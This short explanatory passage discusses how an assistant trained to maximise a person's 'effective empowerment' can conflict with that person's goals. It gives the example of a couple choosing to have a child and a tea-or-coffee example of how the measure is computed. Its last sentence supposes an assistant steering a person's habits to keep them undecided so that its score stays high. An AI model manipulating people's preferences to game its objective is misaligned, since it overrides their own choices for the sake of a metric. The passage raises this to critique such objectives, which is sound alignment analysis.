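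Maximising someone's options can also conflict with their goals when those goals reduce their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who can travel less freely after having a child, and warns that an assistant shouldn't hinder them from having one for that reason.

Settling on a favourite reduces effective empowerment in the same way, because the measure depends on how varied a person's choices are. Someone who picks tea or coffee with equal probability has one bit of effective empowerment each morning. Someone who picks tea 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and someone who always picks tea has none, even if both drinks are available. If the assistant could affect the person's habits, it would score best by keeping the person undecided.
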